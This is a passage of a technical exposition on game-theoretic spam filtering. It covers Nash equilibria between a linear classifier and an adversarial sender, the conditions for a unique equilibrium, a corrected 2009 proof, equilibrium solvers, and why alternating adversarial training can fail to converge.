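|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Animal–vehicle mix-ups | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Any error | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Knowing roughly what the opponent wanted raised accuracy by 6 percentage points against that opponent and by 5 on unaltered images. When the opponent in fact wanted any error, the mistaken assumption lowered accuracy by 12 points. Ehrenberg and colleagues also tried more exact assumptions, in which the opponent had one particular target for each class. When the assumption was right, accuracy was 6 to 10 points higher on average than with adversarial training. When it was wrong in the worst way, accuracy fell below that of adversarial training, and training across all the single-target opponents reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.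 Whether worst-case training is too pessimistic therefore depends on how likely the learner is to be wrong about the adversary, and how badly.

### Why stronger regularisation is not enough

In the one-message example, the equilibrium classifier looks like an ordinary classifier with a heavier penalty on large weights. Raising ρ₋₁ from 1 to about 1.20 in ordinary training also gives w ≈ 0.346. This is bound to happen with only one feature, because the weight can only be larger or smaller.

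Two features are enough to show how the two methods differ. Let the spam message contain the word "pills" and a link to a shop, each with the value 1. The spammer can tone down the word but needs the link. Everything else is as before. Ordinary training gives both features a weight of about 0.337, and their weights stay equal at any strength of regularisation because the features are identical in the training data. At equilibrium the spammer lowers "pills" to about 0.813, and the weights are 0.290 for the word and 0.356 for the link. Compared with ordinary training, the learner has moved weight from the word to the link, which the spammer cannot change. Globerson and Roweis criticise ordinary regularisation on similar grounds, saying that it spreads weight evenly over the features but is too generic to fit the particular threat. Their own method would also treat the word and the link alike,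 unless the learner ruled out deleting the link.

The two methods are closer when all features are equally easy to change. With the squared-distance penalty, the adversary shifts each message in the direction opposite to w, and part of the effect on the learner is exactly the same as changing ρ₋₁. The rest comes from the change in decision values. The adversary moves spam closer to the boundary, where it influences the weights more than it would in ordinary training, and this changes the messages' relative influence as well as the overall size of w.

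On samples of 400 real emails, Brückner and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression and support vector machines never gave the equilibrium weights. The distance between the weight vectors ranged from 0.01 to 2. Another value of the regularisation parameter ρ₋₁ might have closed this gap. Stronger evidence that tuning would not close it comes from their tests on later mail, where ordinary filters with tuned regularisation did worse than equilibrium filters.

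### Why correcting for a passive shift is not enough

The best-studied learning methods that allow for drift deal with covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. The usual correction needs a sample of new, unlabelled inputs. The learner weights each training message by its probability in the new data divided by its probability in the old data, then trains as usual. Brückner treats this as a prediction game in which the learner moves last, after seeing the adversary's data.

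Reweighting cannot create messages that the old sample lacks. In the one-message example, the only message available to weight stays at x = 1 while the spam moves elsewhere. Suppose the learner instead obtains the altered message with its label. The spammer has adapted to the ordinary classifier by moving the message to x = 0.769, and retraining on it gives w ≈ 0.335. This weight would be right if the shift had an outside cause, such as new slang or a failing sensor, but here the old classifier caused it. Because the new weight is smaller, the spammer has less to gain from a disguise and moves the message back to about 0.810, so the learner has fitted its filter to data that will no longer arrive. Further rounds of retraining lead to the equilibrium in this example, but they need not in other games.

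Brückner also tested corrections for covariate shift on real spam, and they hardly outperformed ordinary training.

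## When an equilibrium exists and when it is the only one

Whether a prediction game has an equilibrium in pure strategies depends on the shape of the costs and on the choices open to each player. The word-list game has none, while the one-message game with logistic losses has one at w ≈ 0.346. In their Lemma 1, Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists under three premises:

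1. Both players' losses are convex in the decision value z, and their slope and curvature change without jumps.
2. Both regularisers are strongly convex and equally smooth.
3. Each player's set of possible choices is non-empty, convex and compact, in a space with finitely many dimensions.

A convex set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. A compact set, in this setting, is bounded and includes its boundary.

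The decision value w·ẋ is linear in w when ẋ is fixed, and linear in ẋ when w is fixed. Each player's loss is therefore convex in that player's own choice, and adding a strongly convex regulariser gives each player exactly one best response to each choice by the other. This best response varies continuously with the other player's choice. The rule that replaces any pair of choices with the pair of best responses to them is therefore continuous, and it never leads outside the compact convex set of possible pairs. By Brouwer's theorem, which Nash also used, the rule leaves some pair unchanged, and that pair is an equilibrium.

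Brückner illustrates this with a game in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1. The pairs of choices form a square, with the learner's choice on the horizontal axis and the adversary's on the vertical axis. The adversary's best responses form an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right, and the learner's form an unbroken curve from the bottom edge to the top. The curves must cross, and every crossing is an equilibrium. But they can cross more than once, so uniqueness has to be proved separately.

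The proof requires a linear classifier. In a neural network with several layers, the decision value is not linear in the weights, so a convex loss no longer guarantees that the learner's objective is convex.

### Games that break a premise

The earlier game with one spam message at x = 1 and both regularisation strengths equal to 1 has no equilibrium in pure strategies if the spammer cares only about delivery, so that its loss is 1 if the filter blocks the message and 0 otherwise. The learner keeps its logistic loss, for which ordinary training gave a weight of 0.401. Against any positive weight, the spammer cuts the feature to 0, because the decision value is then 0, the message gets through, and the penalty of one half is smaller than the loss of 1 from being blocked. The learner's best response is then w = 0, since any other weight only adds to its penalty. But a filter with w = 0 blocks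 nothing, so the spammer restores the feature to 1, and the learner goes back to 0.401. A negative weight can't be part of an equilibrium either, because the spammer would leave the message at 1 and the learner would switch to 0.401.

The spammer's best response jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as the weight becomes positive, and because of this gap the two curves can fail to intersect. This is somewhat awkward for the theory, because a message either arrives or it doesn't, and the guarantee of an equilibrium comes partly from replacing the zero-one loss with a smooth one. But a game that breaks the premises may still have an equilibrium. If ρ₊₁ is above 2, the spammer loses more by deleting the feature than by being blocked, and the pair w = 0.401, ẋ = 1 is an equilibrium.

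Yes-or-no features cause a similar cycle. Give the spammer back its logistic loss, lower ρ₊₁ to 0.4, and let the feature be only 1 or 0, like a word that is either in the message or not. When the message contains the word, the learner's best weight is 0.401 and the spammer's cost is 0.914. Deleting the word brings this down to 0.893, made up of 0.693 for the loss and 0.2 for the penalty. So the spammer deletes it, the learner sets its weight to 0, and the spammer puts the word back. If the spammer could choose any value between 0 and 1, the same costs would produce an equilibrium at w ≈ 0.28 and ẋ ≈ 0.62. (Letting the spammer decide at random whether to delete the word would also produce one.)

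In their experiments, Brückner and colleagues used yes-or-no features but let the adversary choose any point in a large ball in the feature space, so their guarantee applies only to a relaxed version of the game. Features that are nonlinear functions of the message can cause the same problem. For example, if the two features are a measurement and its square, all real messages lie on a curve, and the points on the straight line between two of them don't correspond to any message.

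Penalties and limits both keep the players' choices finite. Suppose changes are free (ρ₊₁ = 0) and unlimited. If w is positive, the spammer always gains by making ẋ more negative, so it has no best response. The only equilibrium is w = 0 with ẋ = 0. The filter then ignores the feature, so the spammer is indifferent between all values of ẋ, including 0. Worst-case training with free deletion led to the same useless filter.

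When changes do carry a penalty, the limits hardly matter. With ρ₋₁ = 1 and logistic losses, the learner never chooses a weight above about 1.18 in absolute value, because the penalty on the weight alone would then exceed 0.693, the learner's loss at w = 0. The weight limits how far the adversary will move a message. Brückner and colleagues could therefore make their ball so large that it had no effect, and they describe the restriction as notional.

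Lemma 1 also doesn't cover an adversary whose loss is the negative of the learner's, because the negative of a convex loss is concave. Brückner and Scheffer say that a unique equilibrium cannot be guaranteed in this case. But a strong enough penalty can keep the adversary's cost convex. The curvature of the logistic loss is never more than 1/4, so with one message and one feature the cost remains convex if ρ₊₁ is above w²/4. In the zero-sum example with both strengths at 1, this holds for every weight that the learner would consider.

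The assumptions of Lemma 1 are stronger than existence requires. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists in a much wider class of games, including those where one player's choice restricts what the others can choose. An equilibrium exists if each player's cost is continuous in all the choices and convex in the player's own, and the set of joint choices is convex and compact. The kink in the hinge loss therefore doesn't prevent an equilibrium from existing. Strong convexity and smoothness matter for the proof that there is only one equilibrium.

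### Two conventions for one honest message

Several equilibria can be worse for both players than having no filter at all. Take a single legitimate message with one feature, measured relative to its usual value so that it can be negative. It might be the length of the greeting, with 0 for the ordinary length. The message starts at x = 0, both players have logistic losses, and both regularisation strengths are 0.25. Since the message is legitimate, both players lose if the filter blocks it:

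θ₋₁ = log(1 + exp(wẋ)) + 0.125w²

θ₊₁ = log(1 + exp(wẋ)) + 0.125ẋ²

Write s for 1/(1 + exp(−wẋ)), as before. Setting each player's derivative to zero gives

w = −4sẋ and ẋ = −4sw

Substituting the second equation into the first gives w = 16s²w, so either w and ẋ are both 0 or s = 1/4. If s = 1/4, then wẋ = −log 3 ≈ −1.10 and the equations reduce to ẋ = −w. The game therefore has three equilibria: (w, ẋ) ≈ (1.05, −1.05), (−1.05, 1.05) and (0, 0).

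At (1.05, −1.05), the filter treats long greetings as a sign of spam, and the sender writes a short one. At (−1.05, 1.05), the filter treats short greetings as a sign of spam, and the sender writes a long one. The two conventions work equally well. The table gives the learner's cost first and the sender's second.

| | Short greeting (ẋ = −1.05) | Usual greeting (ẋ = 0) | Long greeting (ẋ = 1.05) |
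|---|---|---|---|
| Filter penalises long greetings (w = 1.05) | 0.425, 0.425 | 0.830, 0.693 | 1.524, 1.524 |
| Filter ignores greetings (w = 0) | 0.693, 0.830 | 0.693, 0.693 | 0.693, 0.830 |
| Filter penalises short greetings (w = −1.05) | 1.524, 1.524 | 0.830, 0.693 | 0.425, 0.425 |

Each player's loss is 0.425 if both follow the same convention and 1.524 if they follow different ones, even though each plays an equilibrium strategy in both cases. The learner could have guaranteed itself a loss of 0.693 by ignoring the feature, which requires no knowledge of the sender.

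Weaker regularisation makes the mismatch worse. With both strengths at 0.01 instead of 0.25, each player's objective value is about 0.03 when the conventions match and about 4.63 when they don't. As the strengths approach zero, this value tends to zero for a match and grows without limit for a mismatch.

The learner, who chooses w, and the sender, who chooses ẋ, are in effect minimizing the same function, log(1 + exp(wẋ)) + 0.125w² + 0.125ẋ². It has two equally low minima, with a saddle point between them at (0, 0), so the players have no conflict and only need to coordinate on one of the minima. The function is convex in each variable separately, as Lemma 1 requires, but it is not jointly convex, because wẋ can be made negative with either sign of w.

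For other strengths, the same calculation gives ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ = s² at any equilibrium away from zero. The equations also imply that wẋ is negative there, so s is below 1/2. The two conventions therefore exist only when ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ is below 1/4. At 1/4 or above, the only equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither player uses the greeting.

Some equilibria can be better than others even when the players are less evenly matched. Brückner plots a game in which the players have different cost functions and their best-response curves cross three times. Both players do worse at one of these equilibria than at another.

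### A test for uniqueness

Solving a game completely, as in the greeting example, is seldom possible with hundreds of messages and thousands of words. A more general test comes from Rosen. Begin with the case of one message and one feature. Collect the slope of each player's cost with respect to that player's own choice:

g(w, ẋ) = (∂θ₋₁/∂w, ∂θ₊₁/∂ẋ)

This is the pseudo-gradient. Its entries are slopes of two different functions, whereas an ordinary gradient contains the slopes of one. At an equilibrium where neither player's choice is at the limit of its allowed range, both entries are zero. The pseudo-Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of g. Its diagonal entries give the curvature of each player's cost in that player's own choice, and its other two entries give how each player's choice affects the other player's slope.

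J is positive definite if d·(Jd) is positive for every nonzero direction d. If this is true at every pair of choices, the game has at most one equilibrium. If there were two, a and a′, then g would be zero at both, and so would d·g, where d = a′ − a. But along the straight line from a to a′, d·g changes at the rate d·(Jd), which is always positive, so d·g is larger at a′ than at a and can't be zero at both.

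The argument is a version of the fact that a function of one variable whose slope always increases can have zero slope at only one point. It also works when an equilibrium lies at the edge of the allowed choices. There, g need not be zero, but neither player can lower its own cost with an allowed move. So d·g is at least 0 at a and at most 0 at a′, which again contradicts its steady rise from a to a′.

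To apply the test, write ℓ′₋₁ and ℓ′₊₁ for the slopes of the two losses with respect to the decision value, and assume for now that both losses have the same curvature κ. The entries of the pseudo-gradient are

∂θ₋₁/∂w = ℓ′₋₁ẋ + ρ₋₁w

∂θ₊₁/∂ẋ = ℓ′₊₁w + ρ₊₁(ẋ − x)

Differentiating once more gives the pseudo-Jacobian, and for a direction d = (u, v) the result is

d·(Jd) = κ(ẋu + wv)² + ρ₋₁u² + (ℓ′₋₁ + ℓ′₊₁)uv + ρ₊₁v²

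The first term is never negative, since the losses are convex. The other three form a quadratic expression in u and v, which is positive in every direction exactly when

ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ > ((ℓ′₋₁ + ℓ′₊₁)/2)²

So it is enough that, at every pair of choices, the product of the two strengths exceeds the square of half the sum of the loss slopes.

If the slopes are exact opposites, they sum to zero and any positive strengths satisfy the condition. A change in the decision value then helps one player exactly as much as it hurts the other. The condition is harder to satisfy when the slopes don't cancel, and hardest when they are equal. This fits the greeting example, where the players' shared interest caused the difficulty.

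With logistic losses and a legitimate message, the learner's and the adversary's slopes both equal s. Their average is also s, which can be arbitrarily close to 1, so the test requires ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ to be at least 1. For spam, the learner's slope is s − 1 and the adversary's is s. Their average is s − 1/2, which lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so a product of 1/4 is enough.

In the greeting example, however, a product of 1/4 was already enough even though the message was legitimate. The test is stricter because it covers every pair of choices, including those in which the filter firmly blocks the legitimate message and s is near 1. None of those pairs can be an equilibrium, because the learner would reverse the sign of its weight. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a game that fails it may still have only one equilibrium.

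### The theorem for many messages

With n messages, the test needs an adjustment because the learner and the adversary may weight the same message differently. Brückner and colleagues split the adversary into n players, one per message, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. They then multiply each message's entry in the pseudo-gradient by c₋₁,ᵢ/c₊₁,ᵢ, the learner's weight for that message divided by the adversary's. Rescaling a player's slope by a positive number does not change that player's best response, but it can make the pseudo-Jacobian positive definite when it otherwise would not be.

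The result is their Theorem 8. If the premises of Lemma 1 hold, the game has exactly one equilibrium under three further conditions:

1. For each label, the two losses have the same curvature at every decision value.
2. The strengths satisfy ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ > τ² (Σᵢ c₋₁,ᵢc₊₁,ᵢ)/(λ₋₁λ₊₁).
3. Either both players give each message the same weight, or the penalty for changing one message does not depend on the changes to the others.

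Here τ is the maximum absolute value of half the sum of the loss slopes, and λ₋₁ and λ₊₁ are the smallest curvatures of the two regularisers in any direction. The proof writes the pseudo-Jacobian J as a sum of three matrices. One contains the curvatures of the losses, and the first condition ensures that its contribution to d·(Jd) is never negative. Another combines the slopes of the losses with the smallest curvatures of the regularisers, and the second condition makes it positive definite. The last contains the remaining curvature of the regularisers, and its contribution is also never negative. The squared-distance penalty automatically satisfies the third condition because it has a separate term for each message.

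For Nash logistic regression, τ is below 1, λ₋₁ is 1 and λ₊₁ is 1/n, since the adversary's regulariser is an average over n messages. A unique equilibrium is therefore certain if

ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ ≥ n Σᵢ c₋₁,ᵢc₊₁,ᵢ

If every message has weight 1/n for both players, the right-hand side is 1. With ρ₊₁ = 8, the value Brückner and colleagues used for their filters, the learner's ρ₋₁ must be at least 0.125.

Unequal weights can change this bound substantially. Suppose there are 100 messages. If both players care almost exclusively about the same ten, which they value equally, the bound rises to about 10. If they care about entirely different messages, it falls almost to zero, because a message can hardly support rival conventions when one of the players is indifferent to it.

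When disguise carries little penalty and ρ₊₁ is small, the bound requires strong regularisation to guarantee a unique equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues find this intuitive, since a learner whose training data are a poor guide to future mail should not fit them closely. The bound is stricter than necessary because it treats every message as legitimate, although spam needs only a quarter as much regularisation. Treating the two classes separately in the same proof lowers the requirement from 1 to 0.625 for a sample that is half spam, like those in their experiments. On real mail, their solvers still reached a single equilibrium with regularisation somewhat below the published bound.

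Brückner and colleagues call the equal-curvature condition a crucial restriction. To see what it does, let the curvatures in the one-message case be κ₋₁ and κ₊₁, and write p for ẋu and q for wv. The squared term in d·(Jd) then becomes

κ₋₁p² + (κ₋₁ + κ₊₁)pq + κ₊₁q²

This is a perfect square if the curvatures are equal. If they differ, it is negative for some p and q, and can be very negative when w and ẋ are large. Enough regularisation would still outweigh it as long as the players' choices are bounded, but the theorem no longer gives the amount needed. A spammer whose revenue falls linearly with the decision value has a loss with no curvature, so the theorem does not cover its game with a logistic learner.

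According to Brückner and colleagues, the condition holds if the learner's loss depends only on yz and the adversary uses the same loss with the sign of z reversed. That is true of the logistic loss, whose curvature is the same at z and −z, but not of every convex loss. The exponential loss exp(−yz), for example, curves steeply on one side of the boundary and is nearly flat on the other, so reversing the sign of z changes the curvature.

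The hinge loss of the support vector machine has no curvature at its kink, or anywhere else, and the test cannot handle it. Brückner and colleagues therefore designed a smooth substitute. Their trigonometric loss is 0 for messages that are safely on the right side of the boundary and equal to −yz for those well on the wrong side. In a band of half-width b around the boundary, it joins the two pieces with part of a cosine curve:

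(b − yz)/2 − (b/π) cos(πyz/2b)

The trigonometric loss and the usual regularisers together define the Nash support vector machine. Its bound is the same as for Nash logistic regression, except that the product must be strictly greater than the right-hand side, because the slopes of the trigonometric loss reach 1, whereas those of the logistic loss only approach it.

### The error in the 2009 theorem

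The first version of the theory had much weaker conditions for uniqueness. Brückner and Scheffer stated in 2009 that a game with convex, smooth losses and strictly convex regularisers has exactly one equilibrium whenever, for each label, one player's loss rises with the decision value and the other's falls. The regularisation could have any strength. The convergence guarantee for their algorithm relied on this theorem.

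Brückner and colleagues report in a 2011 preprint that Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found a flaw in the proof in 2010. Brückner thanks him for pointing it out and helping to revise the proof, and Kanzow co-authored the paper that contains the revised version.

The flaw concerns eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it does not turn. A symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues is positive definite. The 2009 proof split the pseudo-Jacobian into parts and judged the parts by their eigenvalues, but the pseudo-Jacobian is generally not symmetric, and without symmetry positive eigenvalues do not guarantee positive definiteness. For example, the matrix J with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, yet d·(Jd) = −2 for d = (1, −1). A sum of matrices with positive eigenvalues can also have a negative eigenvalue.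 The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) also has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but adding it to J gives a matrix with eigenvalues 6 and −2.

The repaired proof avoids the problem by adding J to its transpose. The sum is a symmetric matrix that gives the same sign as J in d·(Jd) for every direction d, so if its eigenvalues are positive, d·(Jd) is positive for every nonzero d. The proof establishes that they are positive only under the added conditions on curvature and on the product of the strengths.

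A flawed proof can have a true conclusion, but here the conclusion is false as well. Take one spam message in which the word "pills" occurs 14 times, so that x = 14. Both players have logistic losses, and both strengths are 0.1. The learner's loss falls as the decision value rises, while the adversary's loss increases, as the 2009 theorem requires. An equilibrium has to satisfy

w = 10ẋ/(1 + exp(wẋ)) and ẋ = 14 − 10w/(1 + exp(−wẋ))

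These equations have three solutions, and because each player's cost is strictly convex in its own choice, all three are equilibria.

| Weight w | Disguised value ẋ | Learner's cost | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 10.28 |
| 1.23 | 2.37 | 0.13 | 9.72 |
| 0.61 | 7.92 | 0.03 | 6.71 |

In this range, a heavy weight on "pills" makes the spammer remove most occurrences of the word, and the learner then needs a heavy weight to catch the message. If the weight is lighter, the spammer keeps more of them, so the lighter weight is enough to detect the message. The filter blocks the message in all three cases, so the spammer's extra rewriting at the first equilibrium achieves very little.

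Unlike the greeting example, this game involves a conflict, yet both players prefer the third equilibrium to the other two. Their interests are opposed over delivery but not over how much effort to waste on the contest. The slopes reflect this because they no longer cancel once the filter's output is nearly certain, when the learner's slope is almost zero and the spammer's is close to 1.

A mismatch increases the players' losses here as well. A spammer who expects the light filter but faces the heavy one has a loss of about 15.1, more than at any equilibrium. A learner who expects light disguise but faces heavy disguise has a loss of about 0.50 instead of 0.03.

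The product of the strengths in this game is 0.01, far below the 0.25 required for a spam message. Raising both strengths to 0.5 makes the product exactly 0.25 and leaves a single equilibrium, at w ≈ 0.33 and ẋ ≈ 13.35, where the spammer hardly changes the message.

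## Computing the equilibrium, and why alternating training can fail

Solving two equations was enough to find an equilibrium in the one-message examples, but a problem with hundreds of messages and many thousands of words requires an algorithm. Brückner and colleagues give two algorithms and use them to train two kinds of filter. Both algorithms rely on the conditions that guarantee a unique equilibrium.

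### Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine

The two filters differ only in their loss function. The trigonometric loss of the Nash support vector machine is 0 for messages on the correct side of the boundary and outside the band around it, while the logistic loss of Nash logistic regression never quite reaches 0.

This small difference determines which messages affect the filter. When the equilibrium is not at the limits of the players' choices, w is a weighted sum of the transformed messages, and each message's share is proportional to the slope of the learner's loss at that message. The slope of the logistic loss is never zero, so every message contributes. The trigonometric loss is flat for messages that the filter classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, so those messages drop out of the sum. Brückner and colleagues wanted to keep this property, which ordinary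 support vector machines also have.

The adversary's moves differ in the same way. In Nash logistic regression, it changes every message at least slightly unless the filter's weights are all zero. In the Nash support vector machine, it leaves a message unchanged if the message already gets through by more than the width of the band.

### Line search on the Nikaido–Isoda function

A small game shows how the solvers work. Suppose a word is naturally as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The learner chooses the filter's weight a on this word, where a positive weight makes the word count as evidence of spam. The spammer chooses b, which measures how much rarer the word becomes in spam. The costs are

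θ₋₁ = ½a² + 2ab

θ₊₁ = ½b² − 2ab

If the filter treats a word as evidence of spam while spammers avoid it, the filter does worse, so the term 2ab raises the learner's loss and lowers the spammer's. The learner's best response is a = −2b, and the spammer's is b = 2a. Only a = 0 and b = 0 satisfy both, so at equilibrium the filter ignores the word and the spammer uses it normally.

The line-search solver looks for this point by minimising a single function. For any pair of choices, it works out how much each player could save by switching to its best response while the other stays put, and adds the savings:

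V(a, b) = [θ₋₁(a, b) − min θ₋₁(a′, b)] + [θ₊₁(a, b) − min θ₊₁(a, b′)]

The minima are over a′ and b′. Neither saving can be negative, because a player can always keep its current choice. So V is 0 exactly when both savings are 0, that is, at a Nash equilibrium. The Nikaido–Isoda function gives the combined saving for any proposed pair of new choices, and V is its largest value. In the full game, V has one term for the learner and one for each message, weighted as in the uniqueness proof.

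In the small game V works out as 2.5(a² + b²), a bowl with its lowest point at the equilibrium. The solver repeats four steps:

1. Find each player's best response to the other's current choice.
2. Draw a straight line from the current pair of choices to the pair of best responses.
3. Try going the whole way along the line. If V doesn't fall by enough, try a fifth of the way, then a fifth of that, and so on.
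4. Move to the first point that passes, and stop when the moves become negligible.

The solver starts at a = 1 and b = 0, where V is 2.5 and the best responses are a = 0 and b = 2. Moving all the way to the best responses would raise V to 10. Moving a fifth of the way gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, where V is 2.0, so the solver accepts that step. Every later round also reduces V by a fifth.

When the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite, V decreases at first along the line, so a short enough step always works. The uniqueness conditions therefore also guarantee that the solver makes progress. But computing each best response is itself a training problem, and checking V at a trial point requires solving these problems again.

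### Extragradient descent

The extragradient solver avoids these inner problems by using only the slopes in the pseudo-gradient g, which in the small game is (a + 2b, b − 2a). In plain descent, both players move downhill along their own slopes at the same time. Each player's move changes the other's slope, so the pair tends to circle the equilibrium. From (1, 0), downhill is the direction (−1, 2), and a full step leads to (0, 2), which is twice as far from the equilibrium. Plain descent gets closer only if each step is less than 0.4 times the pseudo-gradient. Weaker penalties on a and b lower this limit, and without either penalty, every plain step, however short, leads away from the equilibrium.

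To fix this, the solver takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and then moves from the original point using those slopes. In the small game with both penalties removed, a plain step from (1, 0) with step size 0.25 leads to (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 from the equilibrium. Moving from (1, 0) with the slopes measured at (1, 0.5) leads to (0.75, 0.5), which is 0.90 from the equilibrium.

The solver uses the slopes at the trial point to work out which direction the equilibrium lies in, relative to a plane through that point. If the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite, then by the argument in the uniqueness proof, g at any trial point v forms an acute angle with the direction from the equilibrium to v. The equilibrium must therefore lie on the side that g(v) points away from, when space is divided by the plane through v perpendicular to g(v). The solver shortens the trial step until the current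 point is clearly on the other side of this plane from the equilibrium, then moves the current point to the nearest point on the plane. This brings it closer to every point beyond the plane, including the equilibrium, even though the solver doesn't know where the equilibrium is.

With the penalties restored, the solver again starts at (1, 0). The full trial step to (0, 2) fails the test, but a step one-fifth as long, to (0.8, 0.4), passes. At that point g is (1.6, −1.2), and moving onto the plane takes the players to (0.68, 0.24), which is 0.72 from the equilibrium. If a move would take a player outside its permitted choices, the solver uses the nearest permitted point instead.

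Brückner and colleagues tested the two solvers on samples of 400 emails, running them ten times for each setting from different random starting points. When the regularisation met the uniqueness bound, both solvers reached the same filter, up to rounding error. They still agreed when the regularisation was up to four times weaker than the bound required. With even weaker regularisation, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The line search usually needed only a few rounds, while extragradient descent often needed several thousand, each needing much less computation, and neither solver was clearly faster overall.

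### Kernels

A linear filter can draw a curved boundary if its features are nonlinear functions of the message, but there may be too many such features to list. A kernel function k(x, x′) avoids the list by directly calculating the similarity of two messages, which is the inner product of their feature vectors. To use kernels, Brückner and colleagues write the weight vector and each transformed message as combinations of the training messages:

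w = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ and ẋⱼ = Σᵢ Ξᵢⱼxᵢ

The learner then chooses n numbers αᵢ, and the adversary chooses an n × n table Ξ. If Ξ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the adversary changes nothing. The costs depend on the messages only through their pairwise similarities, so the same solvers apply.

This makes the game much smaller even without a curved boundary. Their email collection with the most messages has 541,713 features, so with 400 training emails the players would have to choose more than 200 million numbers. Writing their choices as combinations of the training emails reduces this to about 160,000.

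Brückner and colleagues assume that the adversary stays within these combinations. When the equilibrium is unique, it already satisfies this assumption. If w or any ẋⱼ had a part at right angles to all the training messages, reversing all such parts would leave both players' costs unchanged and give a second equilibrium. The spammer would still have to find a real message with the features that Ξ prescribes, which can be hard, but the learner needs only the weights.

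### Why not simply take turns?

A simpler method than either solver is to train the filter, let the adversary respond fully, retrain the filter on the changed data, and repeat. This works well in the one-message game with w ≈ 0.346, where each round near the equilibrium reduces the remaining error by a factor of about five.

Alternating training fails in the small game with a and b. If the filter's weight a is 1, the spammer chooses b = 2. The learner responds with a = −4, the spammer with b = −8, and the learner with a = 16. The weight changes sign and quadruples in size every round. If the spammer can change the word's frequency by at most 1 in either direction, the weight stops growing but still alternates between 2 and −2.

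The game has exactly one equilibrium, and both players' objective functions meet the theory's smoothness and convexity requirements. Whether alternating training converges depends on how strongly the players react to each other. Each player's best response is double the other's choice, with the sign reversed for the learner, so a full round multiplies the weight by −4. If the two penalties have strengths ρ₋₁ and ρ₊₁ instead of 1, the factor is −4/(ρ₋₁ρ₊₁). Any positive strengths guarantee a unique equilibrium in this game, but alternating training reaches it only if their product is above 4. The line-search solver computes the same best responses but succeeds because it moves only part of the way towards them.

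### Features that change sides

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that a less artificial game has the same problem. The learner trains a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a squared-weight penalty of strength λ. The adversary can shift every feature of every example by up to ε to raise the learner's loss. It pays no penalty for these changes, so the game is zero-sum. The mean of feature i is μᵢ in the class y = +1 and −μᵢ in the class y = −1, and the features are independent within each class.

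A feature is non-robust if its mean is no larger than the adversary's budget, |μᵢ| ≤ ε. The adversary can then erase or reverse the average difference between the classes. Take a feature with μ = 0.01 and a budget of ε = 0.02. If the classifier gives it a positive weight, the adversary's best response is to shift it by 0.02 against the correct class in every example. The mean for y = +1 falls from 0.01 to −0.01, and the mean for y = −1 rises from −0.01 to 0.01. The feature is now negatively correlated with the label, so a learner who retrains on the shifted data will not give it a positive weight. Once the weight is negative, the adversary shifts the feature in the opposite direction. The means become 0.03 and −0.03, which makes the feature look three times as informative as it is, so the learner has reason to restore the positive weight.

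Balcan and colleagues prove this by showing that the optimal weight never has the opposite sign to the feature's mean in the class y = +1. If it did, setting the weight to zero would lower the penalty, and it would not raise the expected hinge loss because the features are independent and the loss is convex. So if the weight of a non-robust feature is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and if it is negative, it is zero or positive in the next.

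Sign changes alone would not rule out convergence, because the weights could shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues therefore consider data with one robust feature, which equals the true label with probability p, and many non-robust features whose means are below ε/2. If there are enough non-robust features and λ is large enough, the learner always puts at least a fixed share of its weight on them. The signs of these weights keep changing, so the difference between successive classifiers can't go to zero, and training never converges.

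The game nevertheless has an equilibrium in pure strategies. The adversary shifts each robust feature by the full ε but each non-robust feature by exactly μᵢ, so that its mean is zero in both classes. The learner then has no use for the non-robust features and gives them zero weight. Shifting a feature with zero weight makes no difference, so the adversary can't do better with any other shift. The adversary has to hold back on the non-robust features to produce an equilibrium, because shifting them by the full ε would make them informative again.

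Every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier. In a zero-sum game, any two equilibria give the same cost, even if the learner plays its part of one and the adversary its part of the other. If two equilibria had different classifiers, both classifiers would therefore minimise the learner's cost against the same shifted data, but the squared-weight penalty allows only one minimum. A mismatch like the one in the greeting example therefore can't occur.

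For a linear classifier, the learner can find this equilibrium without taking turns. The worst possible shift has a simple formula, and substituting it into the hinge loss gives

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|)

Minimising the average of this plus the penalty is worst-case training as defined earlier, which Balcan and colleagues call optimal adversarial training. In alternating training, the learner chooses its weights as if the last shift were fixed and could be exploited. Training with the formula accounts for how the shift will respond to any change in the weights, so a non-robust feature is never worth using.

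Balcan and colleagues first compared the methods on artificial data with 2,000 features, μ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and a robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time. The classifier trained in alternation with the adversary got every unaltered test example right, but none after the worst shift. The classifier from optimal adversarial training got 70% right in both cases. Ignoring the weak features therefore lowers accuracy substantially when there is no adversary, as the other worst-case methods also do.

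They then trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The adversary could change each pixel by up to about a quarter of its range, and each classifier took five gradient steps between the adversary's moves. After ten rounds, accuracy on altered images was about 80% with optimal adversarial training and about 20% with alternating training. The alternating classifier's weights were also still changing almost three times as much per round as the other classifier's. When the adversary could change pixels by up to three-eighths of their range, the accuracies were about 50% and 0%, respectively. When it could change them by up to half their range, both methods failed completely.

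With one gradient step per round, the two methods had similar accuracy. Compared with one step, taking two lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10 percentage points, and taking three lowered it by almost 20. Training the classifier more thoroughly against the latest attack made it less accurate, as one would expect if full best responses overshoot and partial ones do not.

### Convergence with and without regularisation

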